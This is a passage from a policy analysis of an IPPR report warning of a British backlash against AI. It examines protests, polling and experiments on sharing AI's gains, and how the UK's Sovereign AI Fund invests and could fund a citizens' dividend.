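That is fast growth from almost nothing, but two marches are too few to show a trend. A crowd of hundreds is also small for London, where police estimated that 750,000 people marched against the Iraq war in 2003. Powell and Jung write of a growing number of protests, but one of the articles they cite calls the London movement "a nascent AI protest coalition", and "nascent" seems about right.

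Authors have organised on a larger scale. In March 2026 around 10,000 of them joined in publishing an empty book, the "resistance book" that Powell and Jung mention. They were objecting to a proposed copyright exception for commercial research, a much narrower complaint than opposition to AI. Supporting a book also takes less effort than spending a Saturday marching, so the two campaigns shouldn't be ranked by numbers alone. But a narrow campaign can be effective when most voters are not paying attention, because ministers find it harder to ignore 10,000 professional writers who object to the same clause than a vague unease.

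The QuitGPT boycott is narrower than its place on IPPR's list suggests. Its website attacks ChatGPT for accepting what it calls "Trump's killer robot deal", so the complaint is about one product and American military work. Someone could join by cancelling ChatGPT and paying for Claude instead, without using AI any less. Powell and Jung do not say how many Britons have taken part. Since half the country uses AI every week, the boycott can hardly have put many people off AI altogether.

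Disputes over data centres may be the most likely to spread, because each new site creates its own opponents. Britain has had some, including one in Abbots Langley, a Hertfordshire village where the district council refused permission for a large data centre and ministers approved it on appeal in 2025. But the evidence for a national movement is weak. The restrictions the Tony Blair Institute describes are in Dublin and the United States, and the AlgorithmWatch guide covers Europe as a whole. The guide shows that activists expect more disputes, but it doesn't show how many British communities have had one.

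For now, the protests are small and have different targets, so authors could get everything they want on copyright without the villagers of Abbots Langley gaining anything.

### Votes and laws

American voters have gone much further. On 3 November 2026, people in ten states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centres, according to the broadcaster CNBC. They sided against the data centres almost every time, as Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Opponents complained about electricity and water bills, water use, and air pollution.

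These votes are the best evidence that IPPR's mechanism can work, because worried people organised and soon secured binding decisions. But the 41 places are not a fair sample of the United States, since a measure usually reaches the ballot because local people are already angry. A town that voted 70 to 30 against a data centre might sit next to one that was happy to have it and never held a vote. The measures also concerned buildings rather than AI itself, and someone can oppose a data centre for its noise and power use while still using ChatGPT.

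Voters may find data centres easier to oppose than AI itself, because each one has a specific location, a planning application, a power connection and people living nearby. If a British backlash reaches the law, local planning is a likely place for it to start.

Britain has not had anything similar, but the comparison is a little unfair because British residents can rarely force a binding vote on a building. A developer applies to the council and can appeal if it refuses. Ministers can then take over the appeal and decide it themselves. The same anger that led to a ballot measure in the United States might therefore lead to 2,000 objection letters, a lost council seat or a High Court case in Britain, none of which would appear in a count of votes against AI. And since the government wants more data centres, winning over the council may not be enough for objectors.

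National politics gives even fewer chances to vote on the subject. The next general election need not take place until August 2029, and voters can then choose only between whole manifestos. Parties have started to think about where they stand. PoliticsHome's *Where Are The Political Dividing Lines Being Drawn On AI?* (2026) appeared four days after Burnham's warning. But Britain has neither a moratorium on data centres nor a general ban on using AI, and ministers have yet to produce Labour's AI bill.

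Even so, some of the public supports blunt measures. The innovation charity Nesta commissioned Opinium to survey more than 2,000 adults in late 2025. Horton (2025), in *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns*, reports that 41 per cent believed AI was dangerous and should not be used in the public sector, while 40 per cent trusted public bodies to use it responsibly. This is the closest British evidence of support for the "outright bans on AI deployment" that Powell and Jung fear, and it is a problem for their plan to put AI engineers in hospitals and schools.

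Agreement with the statement is still a weak sign of what people would vote for. The statement combines two ideas, that AI is dangerous and that public bodies should not use it, so someone who strongly agreed with the first might accept both. It also didn't mention any drawbacks, and support would probably fall if a ban meant waiting longer for a scan. By contrast, the 66 per cent in the King's College London survey who wanted close regulation accepted that it might slow development, and such regulation is compatible with almost everything IPPR proposes.

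### What would prove IPPR right

Powell and Jung write that public pressure for moratoriums and bans is "likely to grow" if governments do not put public value first. They give no date or number, so the forecast is hard to test. Almost any rise in pressure would fit it, including another march with a few hundred more people.

A fairer test would require a change that ministers could not ignore. AI might, for instance, reach 10 per cent in the Ipsos survey and stay there for six months, rather than jump for a month after a frightening news story. Authors, parents and residents' groups might start to campaign for the same restriction. The strongest evidence would be a party with a realistic chance of power promising a national moratorium, or ministers abandoning a useful public project because they feared the reaction. One of these would suggest that a backlash was forming, and two or three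 within the next couple of years would mean that IPPR had spotted an important change early.

More worry about AI in the polls should not count as a sign of a backlash, since Britain already has plenty and its politics has mostly carried on as before. Nor should a law against fake intimate images or a requirement to test frontier models, because these are the sort of careful rules that IPPR fears a backlash would crowd out. Burnham's change of tone is a doubtful case. Powell and Jung correctly predicted that the politics of AI would change drastically in 2026, but Burnham was worried about losing control of the technology, and there is little sign that angry voters pushed him to change his tone.

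The forecast is also hard to test because it is conditional. If ministers adopt IPPR's programme and no backlash follows, it will be unclear whether the programme prevented one or none was coming. Comparing places would help. If Scotland, for example, put AI engineers into its hospitals and England did not, and opposition then grew more slowly in Scotland, IPPR would have a much better argument than it has now.

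November's cyber-attack on the Department for Work and Pensions may test part of the forecast sooner, because it could be the kind of incident that unites AI's opponents. It was apparently a crime committed with AI rather than a failure of a company's safety measures, so people may blame the criminals or the department's old computers. But millions of people depend on the department, and many of them have probably never used a chatbot. If AI still ranks near the bottom in polls of public concerns in spring 2027, the backlash IPPR expects will probably require a worse incident or a lot of lost jobs.

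## Whether sharing the gains would reduce opposition

IPPR's warning rests on the claim that receiving a visible share of AI's gains will make people oppose AI less than they otherwise would. This is hard to test. If Britain started paying a dividend and opposition to AI rose from 30 to 40 per cent over the next five years, the dividend may still have worked, because opposition might have reached 50 per cent without it. To find out, researchers would have to compare people who get a share with similar people who don't.

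Most pollsters only ask whether people like the idea of sharing AI's gains, and Americans do. Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* reports a survey of 12,000 Americans by Blue Rose Research, a Democratic research firm. When asked who should own the machines if robots and AI did almost all paid work, more people chose an equal share for every citizen than any other answer. Even Trump voters preferred broad sharing to private ownership. But someone can want a share of AI's profits and still want to stop a data centre near their home. Alaskans are very attached to the yearly dividend from their state's oil fund, but we can infer little from that about how they would feel about oil drilling without it.

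### How a share might change minds

Sharing the gains could reduce opposition most simply through self-interest. If a household received £200 a year that depended on AI companies' profits, a moratorium might cost it money. A share could also make AI seem fairer, which may matter even when the sum is small. Most British adults expect AI's benefits to go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies, and a public stake would at least give them a reason to reconsider. People might also be more likely to believe the government's promises about safety if it had kept its promise to share the money.

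There are also good reasons to expect that sharing the gains would do little to reduce opposition, or would even increase it. People may not notice a few pounds a month, the first payment could be years away, and money does not address the objections of worried parents or angry authors.

Payments can also look like bribes. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked Swiss residents whether they would accept a nuclear waste store near their homes, and about half said yes. When they added an offer of compensation, support fell to about a quarter. Some people who had been willing to accept the store as a civic duty apparently didn't want to sell their consent. A national dividend is less likely to look like a bribe than an offer to one village, because nobody has to agree to anything in return. But if ministers present it as the reason to stop objecting to AI, people may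 well see it as one.

### What experiments have found

No researchers seem to have given people a share of AI's profits and then measured their opposition to AI. In the closest experiments, researchers describe an imaginary technology and vary who gains from it.

*Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss* (Magistro, Loewen and colleagues, 2024) reports a March 2022 survey of 8,033 people in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia, 2,031 of them in Britain. Everyone read about a manufacturer introducing new computer-based technology. One group saw a news story that mentioned only the harm, with up to 150 people losing their jobs and the rest taking lower pay. A second group read that some jobs would go, others would appear and prices could fall, but saw no figures. The third saw tables of exact changes in jobs, wages and prices, which the researchers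 varied at random.

People then rated how fair the company's decision was, from 1 to 5. The average was 3.23 for the story about harm, 3.37 for the tables and 3.68 for the vague account of costs and benefits. This supports Powell and Jung's view that people accept a technology more readily when they can see what it is for, though the vague account's lead over the tables fits that view slightly less well. The researchers suggest that people without figures imagined a better trade-off than the tables showed.

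Of the factors in the tables, price made the largest difference. The average rating was 3.52 when the company's product halved in price and 3.19 when the price stayed the same, a gap equivalent to a third of people giving a rating one point higher. But halving the price of a car is a far larger gain than any likely dividend. Job losses and pay cuts lowered the ratings, while pay rises for skilled workers had no clear effect.

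The experiment therefore supports IPPR's competition policy more than its dividend, because competition tends to lower prices and customers benefit without waiting for a public fund to earn money.

It is also unclear whether people who think automation is fairer will do less to stop it. Magistro and colleagues asked about eight policies, including a tax on automation. Support for them was much the same in all three groups, and retraining was the most popular in each. But they asked only once, after people had seen all their tables, so they could not tell whether people became less willing to restrict automation after seeing the biggest price cuts.

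Another experiment came closer to offering people money. In *Automation from the Worker's Perspective*, Armstrong, Chen and colleagues (2024) surveyed more than 9,000 workers in nine countries, of whom 501 were British and over half were American. Amazon sponsored the survey, but the MIT researchers designed it independently. They told every worker that their employer was about to introduce a technology called Alpha. They promised one group a bonus if Alpha made them more productive, another group a say in how to use it, and the rest nothing.

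The bonus had a statistically significant but tiny effect on workers' view of what Alpha would do to their jobs, raising it by 0.05 on a five-point scale, the equivalent of one worker in twenty moving up by one point. Workers with a bonus also expected Alpha to be better for their job security, perhaps because they took the bonus as a sign that their employer wasn't planning redundancies.

Promising people a say made no significant difference. This is a problem for another part of IPPR's programme, since Powell and Jung cite research suggesting that a voice at work reduces anxiety about AI. But reading one sentence about giving input is very different from having a union negotiate over the software. Armstrong and colleagues make a similar point, and note that workers who felt valued by their employer were more positive about automation. A sentence about an imaginary bonus is also a weak test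 of how people would respond to real money. The result is mostly evidence that merely announcing a dividend would not change attitudes much.

### Data centres and distrust

American data centres offer a harder test, because companies have been promising jobs, tax revenue and donations to real communities that often oppose them anyway. Sagatelova and Becker (2026), in *What's in It for Me?*, describe an online focus group of 100 swing voters that Third Way, a centrist American think tank, held on 2 June. They conclude that opposition to data centres comes less from people's views of AI than from their anger at big companies and government and their distrust of both. Most of the group could accept a new data centre if they thought local people would benefit, but they didn't believe that would happen, and several complained that companies take tax breaks and then fail to deliver the jobs.

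If this is right, sharing the gains would reduce opposition, as IPPR claims, only among people who trust the government or company to pay them. Many opponents are opposed because they lack that trust. A contract that a community can enforce, or money paid before construction starts, would reduce opposition more than a promise would.

The evidence is thin, though, and Third Way itself warns against extrapolating from the group to the whole population. Some of it also suggests the opposite. The organisers showed participants a debate in which the broadcaster Tucker Carlson asked whether 2,000 permanent jobs in Utah could justify what AI would do to other American workers. Participants overwhelmingly sided with Carlson, which suggests many were worried about AI as well as who was building it.

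The National Security Institute at the University of Virginia reached nearly the opposite conclusion after running a randomised experiment that compared reactions to data centres with reactions to warehouses, nuclear power plants and landfills. According to its *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), people weigh the pros and cons of the other facilities but treat a data centre as a chance to judge the whole AI industry. If so, a local benefit such as a new village sports hall would not address their objections to the industry.

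An earlier YouGov survey, of 1,000 Americans in November 2025, suggested that people judge data centres like other big industrial projects, according to its designer, Stephen Ansolabehere, in the Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices*. About 40 per cent supported one in their area and 32 per cent opposed it, and worries about quality of life explained twice as much of the difference in their views as electricity prices did, according to Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026). Both findings may have been right at the time, because data centres became a much bigger political issue in 2026, and people who had seen them as large industrial buildings may have begun to associate them with AI.

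The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project*, a survey of about 3,200 American adults, also asked how much money it would take for people to support a local data centre. Among those who did not already support one, the median answer was $10,000, and 22 per cent said it would take more than $1 million. Respondents had every reason to name a high figure, since they risked nothing by doing it. Even so, a fund would struggle to pay every neighbour anywhere near the median.

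It may be much cheaper to avoid making people worse off than to win them over with payments. E&E News' *What do people know about data centers?* describes a poll in which support for a local data centre halved if it added $10 a month to energy bills. Magistro and colleagues similarly found that pay cuts changed people's views and pay rises did not. IPPR's proposal to make data centres use less power at peak times could therefore prevent more opposition than a payment of the same value. It would not win everyone over, since Third Way's earlier polling found that 41 per cent opposed data centres even if they used no water and added nothing to household bills, against 43 per cent in favour.

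Hearing about local benefits does seem to reduce opposition to data centres. The Rainey Center, an American policy group, reports a net shift of 28 points towards data centres among voters who learned of the benefits to communities. This figure appears to rely on people's own reports of whether the information changed their minds, which usually exaggerate the effect. In the same research, 66 per cent wanted to require developers to sign a community benefits agreement before construction.

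The size of the benefit also matters, especially compared with what the company receives. The AI Now Institute's *The Problem of Data Centers* reports that in Crook County, Oregon, Meta donated about $2 million to the school district over a decade. In 2024 alone, the county gave up $29 million in property tax through exemptions for companies. A resident who knew both figures could reasonably conclude that the county was paying the companies.

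The closest British precedent is onshore wind, where the industry's standard offer to nearby communities since 2013 has been £5,000 a year for each megawatt of capacity. Campaigns against wind farms continued, and in 2015 the government changed the planning rules, making it almost impossible to build one in England until 2024. Opposition might have been stronger without the payments, but they did not prevent the kind of blunt measure Powell and Jung fear. Data centres may also be less popular to begin with. In an American poll reported in ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans' Least Favored Form of Development*, supporters of a local wind farm outnumbered opponents by 21 points, while opponents of a local data centre outnumbered supporters by 20.

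Britain could soon have better evidence of its own. The community money promised to Lanarkshire will grow with every megawatt that comes into use, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *Scotland's first AI growth zone*. Residents will therefore see the building work before they see most of the money. The government has also named AI Growth Zones in north-east England and south Wales. If it surveyed people in all three places now and again in a few years, it could learn whether opposition grew more slowly where the payments were larger. This would be a cheap test of the most important claim in IPPR's report, although it would only show the effect of local payments on local opposition.

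### Trade, farming and earlier automation

Pelc, in *On Paying Workers to Stop Working*, traces the idea of paying people to accept economic change to 1743, when Sir Matthew Decker proposed that workers who lost out from freer trade should keep their salaries, for life if necessary, so that they would look more kindly on the reform. The modern American version is Trade Adjustment Assistance, which offered income support, retraining and medical cover to workers who lost their jobs because of trade. Its supporters hoped it would also reduce resistance to trade deals.

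Many of the people it was meant to help had never heard of it and did not apply, which made it less useful for that purpose. Others knew about such programmes but mistrusted them. A dividend paid automatically to everyone, under a name people recognised, would avoid the lack of awareness but not the mistrust. Trade is otherwise a fairly close comparison with AI, since both spread gains widely while the losses fall on particular people. But a dividend would give a redundant call-centre worker the same as a surgeon, so IPPR's proposed help for people who lose their jobs is closer to what Decker had in mind.

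Generous compensation can fail as well. In 2022 the Dutch government set out to halve nitrogen emissions by 2030. It offered dairy farmers more than the full value of their farms to close them, using a €24.3 billion fund. Farmers protested across the country. "I don't want a bag of money from the government", one of them said. Yet in an earlier poll, 40 per cent of Dutch farmers had been willing to give up their business for the right price. A policy that satisfies 40 per cent of a group can still leave enough angry people to block the roads, and the same could happen with AI. Still, these farmers were losing a family business and a way of life, which is much more than most British critics of AI have lost to it.

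The most encouraging evidence for IPPR is a study of British workers between 1997 and 2017 by Gallego, Kurer and Schöll, which Magistro and colleagues cite. New technology helped workers with middle and high levels of education and slightly hurt those with little. Those who benefited became more likely to vote, and more likely to vote for the party in power. So people seem to reward governments when technology makes them better off. But these workers gained through their jobs rather than through a state payment, and voting for the government doesn't necessarily mean approving of the technology.

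If compensation softened people's views of automation, workers in countries with generous welfare states should be less worried about it. Armstrong and colleagues found that a strong safety net did not predict a better view of automation once they accounted for other differences between workers. The unadjusted results did fit the expected pattern. On whether new technology would be good or bad for people's job security, optimists outnumbered pessimists by 20 points in Spain and 11 in Germany, but by only 1 in Britain, while pessimists led by 5 in the United States.

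### Jobs or money

Powell and Jung's own evidence does not favour a dividend either. They cite Bruenig's *AI could destroy the labor market* (2026) to show that people prefer protecting employment to replacing incomes. It reports a Blue Rose Research poll in which 54 per cent of Americans wanted governments to respond to AI-caused unemployment by "creating good-paying jobs", while 17 per cent preferred "direct income support".

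Powell and Jung overstate this result a little, because creating new jobs is different from protecting existing ones. The wording also skewed the result, since almost everybody likes a good-paying job and "income support" sounds like welfare. Bruenig gives little weight to the figures. He thinks ordinary social democratic policies would deal perfectly well with AI's effects on income distribution, and that searching for special new ones is a distraction.

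But other surveys agree that people prefer jobs. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* reports that 52 per cent of 1,041 people surveyed in 64 countries chose a future with guaranteed jobs, while 39 per cent chose one with a guaranteed income. The sample was young and drawn from the internet, so it does not represent any country. People who chose jobs mostly talked about purpose, identity and the company of others. In Perrigo (2026), *People Want Jobs, Not UBI*, Gina Neff of Cambridge University suggests a more practical reason, which is that people are more confident of getting ahead through work than of the AI economy giving them a good and stable income. Third Way found the same distrust in a different setting.

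Pelc tested this preference more directly in experiments on more than 7,500 Americans, asking whether they would stop working if they kept their full pay, and a quarter refused. People were more willing to halve their hours than to stop working for the same pay, and more willing to take the money from their former employer than from the government. Those whose jobs were most at risk from automation or offshoring were more willing to accept, so the people with the most to fear from AI may be easier to compensate than the example of the Dutch farmers suggests.

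People could receive a citizens' dividend and keep their jobs, so it is a much gentler proposal than paying them to stop work. People don't reject money when they can have it alongside a job. Data for Progress, a left-wing American polling group, found that 74 per cent of voters supported taxing AI companies to pay for job training, and the same share supported it for creating jobs. A smaller majority, 59 per cent, supported a basic income. A dividend could be popular but still calm people less than a convincing plan for their jobs would.

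This is why the evidence supports IPPR's other proposals better. A worker who fears redundancy would gain more from tax rules that reward employers for keeping staff, or from a decently paid care job, than from a small yearly payment. Public services may also do more than cash. When the Collective Intelligence Project asked what people would want for their community if AI automated many jobs, 57 per cent chose free services such as health and education, and 10 per cent chose money. That fits IPPR's plan to put AI engineers in hospitals and schools. But when the Project asked how a global AI fund should deliver its resources, 67 per cent wanted cash paid directly to people, and only 9 per cent chose government grants or better services. The Project suspects that people want public services but don't trust public institutions to provide them.

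Retraining is a more doubtful part of the programme, despite its popularity. When the economists Golin and Rauh told workers how likely automation was to cost them their jobs, the workers became no more interested in retraining or changing occupation, though they were more likely to say they would join a union to protect their current jobs. Ramamurti, who favours a jobs guarantee, points out that American retraining schemes for workers hurt by trade have a poor record.

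Another reason for Powell and Jung to put employment first is that workers keep some bargaining power as long as the economy needs them, since they can strike or leave for a competitor. People who live on a dividend have only their vote to protect it, and a future chancellor could cut it in a single budget. But jobs are much harder to promise than payments, because the Treasury cannot make a law firm hire trainees it no longer needs. If AI does remove work faster than the economy creates it, the dividend that people now rank below a job may become the only part of the offer that a government can reliably deliver.

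## What Britain's Sovereign AI Fund does

Powell and Jung want the Sovereign AI Fund to provide part of the income for a citizens' dividend, but ministers created the fund to help British AI companies grow and to keep them in Britain. Much of the help it offers gives the state no shares.

### Who runs the fund

The fund buys its shares through British Technology Investments Ltd (BTI), a company the government already owned. Narayan (2026), in *Sovereign AI Fund*, a written answer to Parliament, said that an independent Investment Committee makes the vast majority of decisions on individual companies, while BTI's board can take the exceptional ones. The board also reviews the fund's performance, and a Sovereign AI Strategy Board oversees the whole programme.

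Keeping ministers out of individual deals is sensible because a minister might favour a company in a marginal constituency, or keep paying for a failing one to avoid admitting a mistake.

A managing partner sets the investment strategy and leads the deals, according to Sovereign AI's job advertisement, *Managing Partner*. The chair is James Wise, who kept his job as a partner at Balderton, a private venture capital firm, according to TechRound's *UK Government launch Sovereign AI Unit*. Balderton could already own shares in a company that seeks public money, which would give Wise a conflict of interest. The independent committee reduces that risk, provided Wise stays out of such decisions. The MP who questioned Narayan also asked what part the chair plays in approving investments, but Narayan did not address that in his answer.

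### What companies get

The fund makes early investments of up to £10 million, alongside private investors and on market terms, according to its strategy, *From investment to sovereignty* (2026). Its website gives a range of £1 million to £10 million in one place and £1 million to £20 million in another. The £20 million figure may include grants and contracts, which can be worth up to another £10 million.

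Companies can also get up to a million GPU hours on public supercomputers. GPUs are the chips that train and run most AI models, and a GPU hour is one chip working for an hour, so a million hours equals a thousand chips running for six weeks. By June 2026 the fund had received more than 200 applications for a total of 67 million hours, and it doubled the supply, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026).

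The government pays for up to ten fast-tracked visas for each company in the fund's portfolio and promises a decision within one working day. Lewis Silkin's *Sovereign AI Fund promises fast-tracked visas for global AI talent* (2026) puts the cost at £3,000 to £14,000 per person, so a company could save at most £140,000. The speed may matter more than the money to a start-up competing with an American company for the same researcher.

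The fund also offers grants of up to $12 million for AI datasets and automated laboratories, according to the International Trade Administration's *UK AI Sovereign Fund Grant*, an American government summary. Companies that win contracts under the £100 million public-services competition keep the intellectual property they create, according to Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment*. The state gets a new tool for the health service, but the contract gives the state no share of the profit if the company later sells that tool around the world.

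Only part of the fund's budget buys shares, which matters for any dividend. At the launch in April, the UK government put the research and development offer at £282 million. If that comes out of the original £500 million, about £218 million is left for investment.

In October HM Treasury announced another £60 million for the fund's direct investments and added physical and industrial AI to its focus, which broadly means AI in machines such as robots and factory equipment. The fund already covered computing, new kinds of AI model, health, scientific discovery, and AI safety and testing. A month later, the government said the budget had added £140 million to the fund. That figure probably includes the £60 million, as the part for buying shares, which would make the fund's total £640 million.

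### The investments so far

By the end of November 2026 the fund had at least seven companies in its portfolio:

- Callosum, the first, makes software that divides AI work between different kinds of chip. Its founders started it in Cambridge, and the fund announced the investment on 16 April, according to Sovereign AI's *Our first investment* (2026).
- Ineffable Intelligence is trying to build AI that discovers new knowledge. The British Business Bank, a state-owned development bank, invested as well, according to DSIT's *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge*.
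- Isomorphic Labs uses AI to design medicines. The fund joined a larger fundraising on 12 May, as described in UK Government's *Government’s Sovereign AI invests in British-founded AI company*.
- OLIX, which designs AI chips, and CuspAI, which uses AI to find new materials, both appear in Sovereign AI's *Portfolio Careers*.
- Fractile also designs AI chips. On 11 November the fund and the British Business Bank joined a round of more than £500 million that valued the company at over £5 billion, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026).
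- Agon builds a virtual battlefield for training and testing defence AI. On 23 November the fund joined a $70 million round that valued it at $450 million, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence* (2026).

The government does not disclose how much it has invested in each company. DSIT said the figures are commercially sensitive and that venture funds normally keep them private. That is true of private funds, but without the figures taxpayers cannot work out how much of any of these companies they own.

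### How a stake becomes money

Take an imaginary start-up that does very well:

1. The fund pays £5 million for new shares. The investors agree that the company is worth £50 million with this money in the bank, so the fund owns 10 per cent.
2. The company needs more money and sells new shares to other investors, who end up with 20 per cent of it. Every earlier shareholder's portion shrinks by a fifth, and the fund's falls to 8 per cent. This is called dilution. After three such rounds the fund has 5.1 per cent.
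3. A larger company buys the start-up for £1 billion, or the start-up floats, meaning that it lists its shares on a stock exchange. The fund sells its shares for about £51 million, roughly ten times what it paid.

A diluted stake can still gain value. If the second round values the company at £200 million, the fund's 8 per cent is worth £16 million, up from the £5 million it paid for 10 per cent. The fund could keep its 10 per cent by buying more shares in every round, but this gets expensive as the price rises. Dilution harms the fund most when the company does badly, because later investors often negotiate the right to get their money back first.

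The whole process can easily take ten years. Until somebody buys the shares, a high valuation gives the state nothing to spend.

Most start-ups never get that far. Correlation Ventures, an American investment firm, looked at more than 21,000 venture deals from 2004 to 2013 and found that about 65 per cent lost money, while about 4 per cent returned at least ten times the investment. An investor can lose no more than the original stake, but the potential gain is unlimited, so a few companies usually provide most of the return.

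Suppose a fund invests £10 million in each of 50 companies. Thirty return nothing, 12 return £10 million each, seven return £30 million each and one returns £500 million. The fund has turned £500 million into £830 million. Without the best company, it would have turned £490 million into £330 million, losing about a third of its money.

Failures also tend to come before successes, because a company can run out of money in two years but takes much longer to become worth billions. By the next general election, ministers could have several bankruptcies to explain and no returns yet from the successful investments.

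The price matters as well as the choice of company. If the fund put £10 million into Fractile at a valuation of £5 billion, it bought 0.2 per cent of the company. Fractile would have to be worth £250 billion for that stake to repay the fund's original £500 million, even with no further dilution. The same £10 million would have bought about 3 per cent of Agon, which would have to be worth about £17 billion. The fund's strategy is usually to invest early, and it should, because a company valued at £5 billion has already done much of its growing, though Fractile may still be an excellent company.

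### Where the returns go

BTI buys the shares, so the money from a sale would go to BTI first. Ministers do not seem to have announced what would happen to it next. Under the usual rules for British public money, BTI could reinvest the proceeds if the government let it, or pay them to the department that owns BTI. The department would need the Treasury's permission to keep the money. Otherwise it would go into the Consolidated Fund, the government's main account.

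None of these routes leads to a payment to citizens, so ministers would need to make a new rule to share the returns as IPPR wants.

*Britain's Sovereign AI Bet*, a guide to the fund by the law firm Travers Smith, explains that taxpayers are meant to benefit from some of the upside. If a sale raised £51 million, the Treasury could borrow that much less, but few taxpayers would notice the benefit.

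When it announced both November investments, the Cabinet Office said the government was ensuring that the returns from new technology "directly benefit British workers". It presumably meant jobs, such as those Fractile could create when it expands in Bristol.

### The dispute over American owners

In July 2026, Tom Darling reported in *Who owns the future?*, an article for the *New Statesman*, that more than one in three of the companies the fund had backed were US-owned. Darling runs The New Contract, a campaign group that obtained the information through freedom of information requests. The government had also attached no conditions to the investments. Darling concluded that the state was "helpless" to stop the companies from moving abroad or selling themselves to a large American technology company.

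The finding is important but hard to interpret, because Darling does not name the companies or say which sold shares to the fund and which received only supercomputer time. Reeves said in June, in *Chancellor Rachel Reeves speech at the AI Adoption Summit*, that the fund had made three equity investments and supported six companies. The six are probably those that received supercomputer time at the launch. If Darling's figure covers all nine companies, at least four were US-owned, and at least one of those had received no equity investment.

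Isomorphic Labs is very likely one of the four. Alphabet, Google's American parent company, launched it in 2021. It is based in London and employs scientists there, so the fund can reasonably call it part of the British industry, but Alphabet has little need of British taxpayers' money to fund it.

"US-owned" can also describe both a branch of Google and a start-up with British founders and 60 staff in London. The start-up may have a parent company in Delaware because American investors prefer to buy shares in American companies. The fund evidently sees this as a problem it can fix, since Travers Smith reports that the fund will pay the legal fees of an overseas start-up that wants to become a British company.

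According to Sovereign AI, companies that received only computing time had to show that they did substantial AI research in Britain, a test of where people work rather than who owns the firm. The government kept a right of first refusal on later investment in some of these companies. This gives it a chance to buy shares later, at their price at the time, but no share in any value the free computing has already added.

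Darling goes too far in calling the state helpless. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, ministers can block a takeover that threatens national security, and buyers of AI companies often have to notify the government before completing a deal. But the Act would not stop a company from gradually moving its researchers to California, and it does not let ministers block a sale simply because Britain would lose the profits.

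Darling's article includes no response from the government, but the fund's strategy suggests it might argue that good support will help companies put down "roots" and make them want to stay. That could work for a laboratory that depends on NHS data or a British supercomputer, but the argument is less convincing for a software company whose staff could work anywhere.

### Control, growth and profit

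The fund's aims conflict most sharply when it sells a stake. A venture fund makes money by selling shares, and the highest bidder for a successful British AI company may well be American. Sovereign AI's strategy names DeepMind and Arm as British successes, but Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for about £400 million, and Japan's SoftBank bought Arm in 2016. If the fund had owned 5 per cent of DeepMind, it would have received about £20 million from the sale but lost the company it was supposed to keep in Britain.

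The fund could refuse to sell, but a small shareholder can rarely stop everyone else from selling. Ministers could ask for a "golden share", which gives its owner a veto over certain decisions, or make companies promise to keep their research in Britain. Other national funds often ask for such promises, according to Bristows' *State capital meets supercomputing*.

Conditions would make private investors pay less for a company, though, because a company that cannot sell itself to Google is worth less to them. The best start-ups also have other offers. Horton (2026) reported in *UK launches £500m ‘Sovereign AI’ fund to scale homegrown tech champions* that British AI firms raised £6 billion of venture capital in 2025 and more than half that amount in the first quarter of 2026. If the government's money came with heavy restrictions, the companies most willing to take it might be those that could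 not raise money elsewhere.

Supercomputer time, fast visas and government contracts are much harder to get from a private investor, so the government could attach conditions to this support with less risk of driving companies away. For example, a company that received a million free GPU hours could still move its research abroad, but might have to repay their value if it did so within five years.

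A company that tests whether AI agents are safe to use might also support growth by helping hundreds of British businesses, yet never make much money itself. Narayan told Parliament that the government would judge the fund on how well it grows important AI companies, anchors them in Britain, attracts private capital and strengthens the wider industry. He mentioned value for money and the usual controls on public spending, but no profit target. The fund could therefore meet most of the aims ministers set for it without producing any money for a dividend.

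### Whether Britain should spend more

In the summer of 2026 the US government placed export controls on Anthropic, and the company's most capable models briefly became unavailable worldwide. Darling treats this as a warning about depending on American companies. None of the fund's seven companies could have offered British users a replacement for Claude.

IPPR's *Locked in*, published in November, starts from the same danger. Powell, Prakash and Jung add that the United States has asked AI companies to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute. Withholding them would weaken the institute however much money Healey gave it, because its staff need access to models to test them.

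Powell and her colleagues describe two camps. One thinks Britain cannot compete, so it should accept dependence and negotiate the best access it can. The other wants Britain to build technology that other countries depend on, so that each side has something to lose from cutting the other off. The fund mostly follows the second camp's approach. Its strategy calls for a "sovereign edge" in a few areas, which is close to what Kendall argued in April.

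The usual model for this is ASML, a Dutch company that makes the only machines capable of printing the most advanced chips. ASML took decades to reach that position, and the Dutch government still restricted its sales to China under American pressure, so having an indispensable company did not free the Netherlands from American influence. Fractile or OLIX would have to do extraordinarily well to give Britain even that much leverage.

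IPPR proposes pooling capabilities with other middle powers. This is more realistic than expecting a £10 million stake to change Washington's behaviour, but it would be slow and contentious. Several governments would have to agree on which country got the factory, who could veto a sale and how to divide any profit. The idea also fits a little awkwardly with IPPR's April proposal, because British citizens would get a smaller return from a jointly owned company.

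The case for a larger British fund is strongest when companies need a lot of money at once. Fractile raised more in one round than the fund's entire original budget. With only £10 million for each company, the fund cannot lead a round that size or protect its stake from dilution, so the company will probably turn to foreign investors. Fractile's investors included CapitalG, which Alphabet owns. The extra £140 million will do little to help if ministers want to own a meaningful share of the most successful companies.

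But spending more on shares would not necessarily produce more British AI. Private investors already pay high prices for the best companies, and billions from the government could push those prices higher. Darling would rather expand public computing, use government purchasing to support domestic alternatives, and set public-interest conditions on private access to public data, energy and land. Start-ups requested 67 million GPU hours, which suggests that computing is in short supply, although any free service attracts applicants who would not have paid for it.

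A supercomputer would also be less likely than a start-up to pass into American ownership, since the government would have to agree to sell it. But free computing time, unlike shares, earns no financial return, so the spending that most increases British control of AI may contribute the least to a dividend.

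## How a public fund could share AI's gains, and how much it could pay

Ministers have no plan to pay the Sovereign AI Fund's returns to citizens. IPPR wants one, and politicians in Britain and the United States have proposed larger funds with the same aim. They disagree mostly about whether a government should buy the public's shares, ask for them in return for help, or take them by law. The choice matters because the British fund is far too small to pay everyone a noticeable sum.

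### What a public stake insures against

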